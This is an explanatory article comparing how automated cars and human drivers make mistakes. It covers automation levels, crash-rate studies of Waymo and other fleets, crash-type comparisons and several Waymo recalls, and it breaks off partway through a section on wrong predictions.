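# How the failures of automated cars differ from human driving errors, and what passengers can anticipate

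## What kinds of mistakes do human drivers and automated cars make?

An automated car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate. Most such cars only help a human driver. An *automated driving system* consists of the hardware and software that do all the driving with no human supervising, and a *robotaxi* is a taxi that uses one and has no human driver on board. Passengers can now hail robotaxis in several American cities. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, also lists Atlanta and Las Vegas among the cities with robotaxi services.

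Human drivers look away from the road, drive too fast, misjudge gaps and fall asleep. Automated cars don't get drunk or sleepy, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police. But automated cars also make mistakes, including some that hardly any human driver would make and that passengers may not recognise from their experience of human driving.

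### Who is driving

The usual scale for driving automation has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers. At Level 0, the car at most warns the driver or steps in briefly, for example with emergency braking. At Level 1 it continuously helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. Here, *driver assistance* means Level 2, where the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stands ready to take over. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over when prompted. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, needs no human as long as it stays within its limits. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any conditions, but none exists.

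A Level 4 system is limited to its *operating conditions*, which are the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which it is approved. Engineers call these the operational design domain. A robotaxi might cover one part of a city but not its airport, or run in rain but not in snow. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, treats the level and the operating conditions together as the developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do.

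An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment and defines what the human is supposed to do, whatever they actually do. Someone who reads messages while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

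When a car using driver assistance drifts towards the kerb, the human is meant to catch the error, so a crash usually needs two failures, one by the system and one by its supervisor. Supervisors do fail, which IIHS links to the monotony of watching and to many drivers trusting the technology too much. A robotaxi passenger has no supervising to do. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 4 passenger does not have to drive, take over, or work out how to bring the car to a safe stop. Some robotaxis may not even have a steering wheel or pedals. The system therefore has to detect its own errors or leave them to remote staff.

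### One left turn, step by step

Intersections are useful for showing how an automated driving system works because they are hard for everyone. In a national survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, NHTSA found that about 36% of the vehicles were turning or crossing at an intersection just before the crash. Suppose a robotaxi in an American city is waiting at a green light to turn left across oncoming traffic, while a pedestrian stands at the kerb of the street it is about to enter. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, divides the system's work into functions that correspond closely to the steps below.

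1. **Localisation.** The software works out where the car is, down to the lane, typically by matching sensor readings to a detailed stored map. If road workers moved the lane lines last week, the map is wrong, and the car may place itself in a lane that no longer exists.
2. **Perception.** Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the junction. From their data the software picks out objects and gives each one a position, a size and a label such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. It also reads the traffic light and the stop line. It can miss an object, mislabel it, or register a "ghost" where the road is empty.
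3. **Prediction.** For everything that might move, the software estimates a path over the next few seconds. The oncoming car may go straight on or turn off, and the pedestrian may wait or step out. An error here means that the car has seen everything correctly and still expects the wrong thing.
4. **Planning.** Given those forecasts, the software chooses a path and a speed that should be both lawful and free of collisions. It can fail to give way, pick too small a gap, or settle on a plan that is safe but baffling to other people.
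5. **Control.** The car turns the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Errors at this stage include braking too late and straying from the chosen path.

The car also has to communicate, for instance with its indicators, and monitor itself for signs that a part is underperforming. It repeats the whole cycle many times a second, so its plan for the turn can change partway through.

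Sometimes the software cannot find an acceptable plan, for example when a fire engine blocks the exit from a junction. The car then has two main options. It can request *remote assistance* from staff elsewhere, who answer its queries or suggest a path but usually don't steer it. Or it can make a *fallback stop*, pulling over or halting where it is. Engineers call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. The name can be misleading, because a car that halts in the middle of a junction may reduce one risk while increasing another.

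An automated car can detect another vehicle and still crash because it wrongly predicts what that vehicle will do. In June 2022, a robotaxi from Cruise, a company that has since left the business, began a left turn between two cars. According to *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, the robotaxi had chosen a workable path but braked hard halfway through the turn and stopped in the junction. Its software had predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius was about to turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The stop left the robotaxi in the path of the Prius, which went straight on and hit it, injuring passengers in both cars.

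It is harder to establish how often each step fails. California requires companies that test automated cars to report every disengagement, when the system hands back control or the test driver takes it. Khan and colleagues sorted the reports for 2022 and 2023 by cause. Prediction accounted for about 24%, planning for 21%, perception and system faults for 17% each, control for 11% and localisation for 9%. These shares roughly indicate where the difficulty lies, but they are a poor guide to how robotaxis perform in service. Test drivers started about 86% of the disengagements, some purely out of caution, and each company used its own definition of a reportable event. Apple filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports. The share for planning fell from 30% to 9% between the two years, but changes in which companies were testing and how they described events probably explain as much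 of that drop as any change in the technology.

Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of more than 2,500 reports from 2021. Only 14% involved a fault, such as a hardware failure or a software bug. In 69%, the system worked as built but performed inadequately, for example by missing an object or predicting a wrong path. An automated car in perfect working order can therefore still make a mistake that causes a crash, as can a sober, healthy and well-rested person.

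### How human drivers go wrong

A case from NHTSA's crash survey resembles the Cruise crash. One night a woman driving a Ford Taurus turned left at a signalled intersection, across the path of an oncoming Honda. Headlight glare from other traffic obscured her view of the Honda, but she thought she had time. The investigators recorded that she had misjudged either the gap or the Honda's speed. The Honda's driver had been talking to a passenger and had assumed that the Taurus would stop. Both left turns ended in a collision because of a wrong estimate of what an oncoming car would do, but any driver can imagine why the woman's estimate was wrong.

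The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey is still the usual source for how human drivers err. Between July 2005 and December 2007, NHTSA's researchers went to crash scenes before the police had cleared them, interviewed the people involved and inspected the vehicles. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) attributes the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, with the rest unknown. These figures come from 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

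The table gives the driver errors by type, with the closest step in an automated system alongside.

| Type of human error | Share of driver-related critical reasons | Examples | Closest step in an automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Inattention, distraction, failing to look properly | Perception |
| Decision | 33% | Driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging a gap, wrongly assuming what others will do | Prediction and planning |
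| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting, poor steering | Control |
| Non-performance | 7% | Mostly falling asleep | Self-monitoring, loosely |
| Other | 8% | | |

Khan and colleagues expect automated systems to share recognition, decision and control errors with people and to add errors of their own. Localisation errors are the clearest addition, since a human driver can stay in lane without knowing which street they are on. Even errors of the same type have different causes. Most human recognition errors are failures of attention, in which the driver did not look or looked without taking in what was there. A robotaxi's sensors don't get distracted, and when its perception fails, the software has often received the data but misread them.

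People who promote automated cars often quote 94% as the share of crashes that human error causes, and some infer that removing the driver would remove nearly all crashes. NHTSA warned against reading the figure as a share of crashes caused by human error. The critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain of events, and the agency did not intend it to identify the cause of a crash or assign blame. In one of the survey's cases, a pickup driver on a wet urban highway tried to pass a minivan, lost control, and hit a concrete barrier and then the minivan. The pickup's rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers noted the tyres and the rain as associated factors, but they assigned the critical reason to the driver, for going too fast in heavy rain. The crash therefore counts toward the 94%, though better tyres might have prevented it.

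The second step fails too, because automated cars make errors of their own. The former NHTSA adviser argues in IEEE Spectrum that automation moves human error from driving to writing the software, where it can go unnoticed until the wrong situation arises. That is a fair objection to the claim that automation will eliminate 94% of crashes, but crash data are needed to tell whether the new errors will be as frequent as the old ones.

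The survey is also old, and its researchers finished before most drivers owned a smartphone. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (revised 2018), it covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that an ambulance attended and in which a car needed towing. It therefore left out the hours between midnight and 3 a.m., when drivers in fatal crashes were most likely to be drunk in 2024.

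No newer survey of the same kind has replaced it, but NHTSA publishes yearly counts of deaths in crashes that involved particular behaviours. In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads:

- **Alcohol.** NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) counts 11,904 deaths, 30% of the total, in crashes where at least one driver was over the usual legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood.
- **Speeding.** The figure in NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026) is 11,288 deaths, or 29%. It includes driving too fast for the conditions as well as breaking the limit.
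- **Distraction.** NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) attributes 3,208 deaths, or 8%, to crashes in which a driver was reported as distracted.

The shares can't be added together because the categories overlap. For example, 37% of the speeding drivers in fatal crashes were also over the alcohol limit. The counts also don't show what caused the crashes. NHTSA states that a death in the alcohol category means only that a drunk driver was involved.

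The distraction figure is probably much too low. Police can test a driver's blood, but they usually learn about a distraction from a witness or the driver, and some states' crash forms have no box for it. NHTSA also cites another estimate, based on a study that observed people as they drove, that distraction was involved in 29% of all crashes in 2019 and linked to 10,546 deaths. Handling a device at the wheel also seems to be getting more common. In NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026), the share of drivers observed doing so rose from 3.0% in 2023 to 4.5% in 2024.

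None of the three is a separate type of error under the 2005–07 survey's classification. Alcohol makes a driver worse at noticing, deciding and steering at once. An automated car has no equivalent condition that sets in and wears off within hours, though a dirty sensor or an outdated map can also impair several of these steps at once.

### What counts as a failure

Human drivers and automated cars can both fail without crashing. A crash is the most obvious failure, as when a driverless Pony.ai car ran into a sign in October 2021, but running a red light on an empty street is also a failure. So is a dangerous manoeuvre that doesn't end in a collision. IEEE Spectrum describes, for example, Cruise cars that drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines. A car can also fail by not moving. In February 2023, a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco street and held up traffic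 because someone had not fully closed a back door. Human drivers make the first three kinds of mistake every day, but they seldom make the last, because a person whose car still runs will nearly always find a way to move it.

Safety figures can leave out failures that the broad definition includes. Companies and researchers usually report crashes per *rider-only mile*, a mile driven with no human driver in the car, whether or not a passenger is aboard. They compare this rate with a *human benchmark*, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. A car that blocks a street for an hour without being hit does not raise the rate. The rate also does not show the *crash composition*, the share of crashes of each type. Two fleets could have the same rate even if one was mostly struck from behind at low speed and the other mostly hit pedestrians.

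Robotaxis can fail together in a way that has no real parallel among human drivers. When a person misjudges a gap, the driver in the next car does not misjudge it too. But robotaxis in a fleet share their software, and often their communications network and power supply, so several can fail for the same reason. This is called a *common-cause failure*. In one incident, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote operations centre and stopped together, trapping a human driver among them.

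### Reading a driver

People on the road constantly predict what other drivers will do next, and passengers do the same with their own driver. Four terms help describe how well people can predict what an automated car will do.

*Predictability* is how closely a car's movement matches what an observer who knows its goal would expect. If the station is to the left, a passenger going there expects the taxi to move into the left-turn lane. A taxi that instead goes straight and makes three right turns around the block to avoid a difficult junction may be driving safely, but not predictably.

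*Legibility* is how quickly and correctly an observer who does not know a car's goal can infer it from the car's movement and signals. A pedestrian at a crossing, for example, wants to know whether an approaching car will stop. If the car slows early, they can tell within a second or two. If it holds its speed and brakes firmly at the last moment, it may stop in the same place, but the pedestrian has to guess for most of the approach. A passenger who knew that the car always brakes that way would not be surprised, so the same movement can be predictable to one person and illegible to another.

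*Error legibility* is how well people can see that a driver is making a mistake, understand what kind it is and foresee what comes next. Weaving between the lines at 1 a.m. is a highly legible error. Other drivers suspect that the driver is drunk or sleepy, expect more weaving and keep their distance. The Cruise car's error in the 2022 crash was plausibly much harder to read. From the outside, its left turn would have looked ordinary until it braked, and the Prius driver could not have seen from the turn that the software had just made a wrong forecast. Legibility does not make an error itself less dangerous, but it can give others time to react.

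*Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability in a given situation. A passenger who grips the door handle at every green light in a robotaxi that has handled thousands of such junctions well probably trusts it too little. After fifty smooth rides on dry streets, the same passenger might trust it too much and sit back as it approaches a flooded underpass, though those rides are weak evidence of how it handles water. Riders adjust their trust mainly by noticing mistakes. If a car's errors are hard to see, a near miss may feel like an ordinary ride, and the rider learns nothing from it.

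## Do automated cars crash less, and in which kinds of crash do they differ?

Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Outsiders can't tell whether other companies' cars do too, because only Waymo publishes a usable count of miles, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They seldom collide at intersections or run off the road, so a large share of their remaining crashes are rear-end collisions. People who look at this mix without the crash rates often mistake it for a weakness of automated cars.

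### Crashes per mile

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers on its website's Safety Impact hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% rarer, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% rarer.

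The Waymo data come from crash reports that NHTSA has required of companies running automated cars since 2021, under its Standing General Order. The data include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and count injuries to anyone involved. The human benchmarks come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo's researchers exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the injury benchmark, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction.

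Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mainly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five places, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

Waymo is evaluating its own cars here, so the study from the insurer-funded IIHS is a useful check. The main obstacle to comparing robotaxis with human drivers is that robotaxi companies had to report bumps no ordinary driver would mention, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) deals with this differently, by leaving out crashes that people would be unlikely to report to the police. The researchers merged duplicates among 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They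 then removed those that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash, leaving 736. From the companies' descriptions, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of these to the police, including doubtful cases. Of the 159, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

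Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin (IIHS gives 4% in its own summary). The Austin figure is almost uninformative because it is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9.

In San Francisco, Waymo's injury crash rate is about 76% below that of human drivers by Teoh and colleagues' figures, and 90% below by Waymo's hub. Much of the difference comes from which human drivers each source uses for comparison. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71, about five times as high. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and its weighting towards the streets its cars use probably explains much of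 the rest. Waymo's choice of area is defensible, since its cars do drive mostly in the dense parts of the city, but the size of the San Francisco reduction clearly depends on that choice.

The two analyses still agree closely on injury crashes overall, at 81% and 82%, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one way of matching the records. It is weaker evidence that the records are accurate, because both analyses rely on crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that it published. Both also include cars travelling empty, which lowers the injury counts.

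### Rates and shares

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type. In the table, the expected number is how many crashes of each type human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The totals come from the overall rates, and the row above the total covers the remaining crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change in rate | Share of expected total | Share of Waymo's total |
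|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% | 8% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 7% | 1% |
| Lateral, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% | 7% | 7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 6% | 5% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% | 5% | 13% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% | 4% | 4% |
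| Everything else | 54 | 18 | −67% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 1,023 | 182 | −82% | | |

Every type became rarer. Front-to-rear crashes nearly halved, from 169 to 88, yet they went from about 17% of all injury crashes to about 48%, because the others fell much further. The arithmetic is short:

new share = old share × (1 − fall in that type) ÷ (1 − fall in all crashes)

Front-to-rear crashes work out to about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes (16.5% × 0.52 ÷ 0.178). When one type of crash falls by less than the total, its share rises even though it happens less often. A headline saying that half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

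Intersection crashes make up the largest share of the injury crashes avoided, about 389 of 841. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and also found a 96% reduction at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. It found no crash type that was significantly more common than among human drivers. People who look away, misjudge a gap or fall asleep while driving tend to have intersection and single-vehicle crashes, so the near-disappearance of these crashes fits what NHTSA's survey showed about human error. The crash counts can't confirm that explanation, though.

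Waymo's mix of crash types may not carry over to other fleets. Among the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, the front of one vehicle hit the side of another in 12 of Cruise's 41 (29%) and 11 of Waymo's 64 (17%). Cruise had 5 backing crashes and Waymo had 1. Without Cruise's mileage, these figures can't be converted into crash rates per mile for both fleets.

### Crash types across all companies

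Comparing each crash type's share of all crashes requires no mileage data, so it can include every company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) is the most careful such comparison so far. It uses federal reports of 2,450 automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2026. Of these, 828 happened from 2021 to 2024, the years for which human data exist. The human data come from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a nationally representative sample of police-reported crashes.

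The two sources describe crashes differently, so Jang had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each company's description and assign it a crash type from the federal scheme. Jang then used two methods to select the reports serious enough to compare with police records. One required a definite sign of severity, such as an airbag deployment, an injury or a tow. The other used a written test of whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both methods.

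Two differences in crash type passed the test. Single-vehicle crashes were a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. Turn-across-path crashes, in which one vehicle turns across another's path, were 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The Cruise car's collision with the Prius in June 2022 was of this kind. Both results agree with the table above, where intersection and single-vehicle crashes fall by more than the total.

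Several other differences disappeared on closer inspection. Jang first counted any crash that ended with a tow, and by that count backing crashes made up ten times as large a share of crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. But fleet operators tow a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. In the full set of reports, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the sample.

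One weak point is the language model, which chose the right crash type in 74% of the cases that Jang could check against other fields in the reports. Its errors hardly matter for single-vehicle crashes, because it tended to assign too many crashes to that type, and correcting for this makes the difference from human drivers larger. The turning result is less secure, because the reports have no field that identifies a turn-across-path crash. Still, the model would have to have missed more than half of these crashes to explain the difference, which seems unlikely.

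Jang also calculated a generous upper limit without the model by counting every collision with another vehicle in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn as a turn-across-path crash. The automated cars' share was still 0.57 to 0.82 times the human share. But when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the settings where automated cars drive, the limit rose to 1.24 or 1.35 times the human share, depending on the definition of driverless operation. Under that weighting, the finding of a lower share depends on the model having classified the descriptions correctly.

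Jang also found that in rear-end collisions, automated cars ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them. The ratio of striking to being struck was 0.121 to 1, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Across all human drivers the ratio is 1 to 1, because each two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck. Jang identified the striking vehicle from the contact areas recorded in the reports. The language model was unreliable for this, correctly identifying the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 cases, apparently because it followed the companies' accounts.

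In junction crashes and sideswipes, automated cars were also far more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, 65% of the automated cars were stationary, against 6% of human-driven vehicles in the same position. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were less likely to be stationary, at 52% against 65% of human-driven vehicles.

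### Do other drivers hit automated cars from behind more often?

A ratio of 0.121 could arise because automated cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead, because others hit them unusually often, or both. The common claim that automated cars get rear-ended more than other cars goes back at least to the early tests in California. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) covers crash reports from September 2014 to March 2017. The most frequent type of crash was a conventional car hitting an automated one from behind, which occurred about twice as frequently as rear-end collisions did for conventional cars.

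That study covered only 26 crashes, according to *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025). Favarò and colleagues also estimated that automated cars travelled about 42,000 miles per crash and conventional cars about 500,000. But California required the testing companies to report damage of any amount, while drivers of conventional cars leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the gap is weak evidence about safety. Later research did little to settle the question. Palit and colleagues list nine earlier studies of automated-car crashes, eight of which used only California's reports, and such studies mostly describe patterns among the crashes.

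In IIHS data on two-vehicle crashes, another driver hit the back of a Waymo car in 13 of its 64 crashes, or 20%, compared with 11% for human drivers. Per million miles, however, this happened 0.26 times to Waymo's cars and 0.43 times to human drivers, a 40% lower rate for Waymo. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead only twice, a rate 91% lower than the human one, which is the main reason they were hit from behind so much more often than they hit the vehicle ahead.

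The 40% reduction is uncertain. With only 13 crashes, the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the data don't rule out a rate equal to that of human drivers. Waymo's hub has more crashes, but its summary doesn't separate those in which the Waymo car was in front from those in which it was behind. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, the Waymo car was in front in about 79 of them. Human drivers would be expected to have 169 such crashes over the same distance and to be in front in about half, or 85. By this rough estimate, Waymo's cars are hit from behind in injury crashes almost as often per mile as human drivers are, and nearly all the improvement comes from running into the vehicle ahead less often. The estimate ignores pile-ups and mixes two definitions of a serious crash, so it is weak evidence.

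The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind more often per mile, but it is also too limited to show that this happens much less often. Crash totals can't show whether the cars' braking surprises the drivers behind them.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

Another widely repeated finding is that automated cars are about five times as likely as human drivers to crash at dawn or dusk, and about twice as likely when turning. It comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024, *Nature Communications*), which matched each of 548 automated-car crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar location, controlling for day of the week and time of day. The study then estimated which circumstances were more typical of the automated cars' crashes.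 The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 1.99 for turning (interval 1.42 to 2.78).

This design includes only crashes, so the odds ratios describe how the mix of crashes differs, not how likely a car is to crash. In Waymo's table, for example, its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes and 94 others, while the expected human numbers were 169 and 854. The odds ratio for front-to-rear crashes is therefore (88 ÷ 94) ÷ (169 ÷ 854), or about 4.7, even though these crashes happened 48% less often per mile. An odds ratio of 5.25 at dusk could likewise go with a rate that is higher than the human one, equal to it or lower. The paper's abstract says that such crashes "occur more frequently", which is easy to misread as a higher crash rate.

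There are two more reasons to be careful with the dusk figure. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's full dataset, which also includes driver assistance, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, against 4.9% of the human drivers' crashes, which is the opposite of the difference they found after matching. They also matched crashes on time of day, so the light was probably similar for most of the crashes in both groups, and the estimate would then depend on the minority where it differed.

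The data also include crashes that happened while a person was driving the test car. In the larger sample of crashes in which a car with an automated system hit the back of a human-driven car, a person was driving the test car in 72% of cases.

Jang found fewer turn-across-path crashes for automated cars. This does not necessarily contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's turning result, because the two studies counted different crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted any crash in which the automated car was turning. Jang counted one kind of collision, whichever vehicle was turning, and included automated cars only when they were operating driverless. An automated car could have few collisions with oncoming traffic and still have minor scrapes on slow right turns. Jang considers the two results not directly comparable.

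Comparing crash rates per mile at dusk requires knowing how far people and robotaxis each drive at that hour. Waymo can't supply the figure for people, because the mileage data behind its benchmark are annual averages.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

All the rates so far compare automated cars with the people actually on the road, including drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that this differs from asking how well a human *could* drive. Waymo has a benchmark for that too, a model of a sober driver who is already watching the hazard. Waymo explained in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that beating drivers at their worst would prove little and that it wanted a benchmark closer to a "nominal safe driver". The model can't produce a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so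 Waymo applies it to particular situations instead.

In Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing the street. Waymo said in its blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child had come out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company also said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

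Outside sources have confirmed part of this. A preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, draws on video from the car and a school camera. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the car's speed as 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone and confirms that it braked. The girl had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Fire department staff examined her at the scene and released her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

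Both impact speeds come only from Waymo. The NTSB's account includes no impact speed or cause. In its post, Waymo doesn't name the paper behind the model or give inputs such as the reaction time it assumed, so nobody else can rerun the calculation.

The claim is at least physically plausible. If both drivers approached at 17 mph and braked equally hard, at about 8 metres per second squared, the one that hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6 would have started braking about two metres later. A car at 17 mph covers two metres in roughly a quarter of a second, and a computer could easily react that much sooner than a person.

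But the comparison seems to take the approach speed as given, and a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same point. Over a fixed distance, equally hard braking removes the same amount from the square of a car's speed. By Waymo's figures, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone.

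An attentive person might have slowed down there before seeing any child. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation five days after the crash, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency set out to examine whether the car had driven cautiously enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, which a model of how fast a driver reacts once the child appears can't determine.

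## Why do automated cars make mistakes that an attentive person would not?

An attentive driver would seldom hit a closed gate or a utility pole in plain view, but Waymo's cars have hit both. People use general knowledge when they drive, such as that poles are solid and that a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck goes. An automated driving system relies only on what its developers built in and what it learned from training data, so it can detect an object correctly and still misjudge how much the object matters or what it will do next.

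Recall reports are the best public record of these errors. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA on a form with separate fields for the defect and its cause. In its reports on defects involving gates, a utility pole, a towed pickup and floods, Waymo left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported". Its descriptions of the defects cover when the cars fail and sometimes at which step, but seldom why.

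### Gates, chains and a utility pole

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers at least 16 times, without injuring anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them, which covers almost everything the software does between sensing and braking. A thin chain reflects few of a lidar's laser pulses, so the cars may have missed some chains. A solid gate should be easier to detect, so a wrong response is more likely there, but Waymo published nothing that would settle which error occurred.

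The closest human error is looking without seeing, which Khan and colleagues list among recognition errors. A driver might well miss a chain across a car-park entrance at dusk. But a driver who hits a gate in daylight has usually been looking elsewhere and would see it at a second glance, while software that misjudges a certain kind of gate may do so on every approach.

The pole is a clearer case. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The software had detected something there, because it had given the object a "damage score", and the score was low. Waymo did not define the term, but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that a car needn't brake for a leaf or a plastic bag. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions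 that all had to hold for such a crash:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the car's map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave it a low damage score.
3. It stood in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

The fourth condition implies that a rubbish bin beside the pole might have prevented the crash, because the car would have steered around the bin. The map should have been a second safeguard. Waymo's specifications called for a hard road edge near poles, but some of these edges were missing, so Waymo added them as well as changing the software.

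Human drivers clip poles in alleys too, usually because they can't see the pole or misjudge the distance. Hardly anyone sees a utility pole and concludes that hitting it would do little harm. The closest human error is mistaking a lump of concrete on the road for a cardboard box.

### Wrong predictions

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that left the pickup partly in the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup at low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car was carrying a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

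Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) identifies the defect as a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's movement. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup it was towing. Vehicles normally move in the direction they point or straight backward, so software that relies on this could expect an angled pickup to leave the lane. This is a likely explanation, but Waymo did not publish the path its software predicted.

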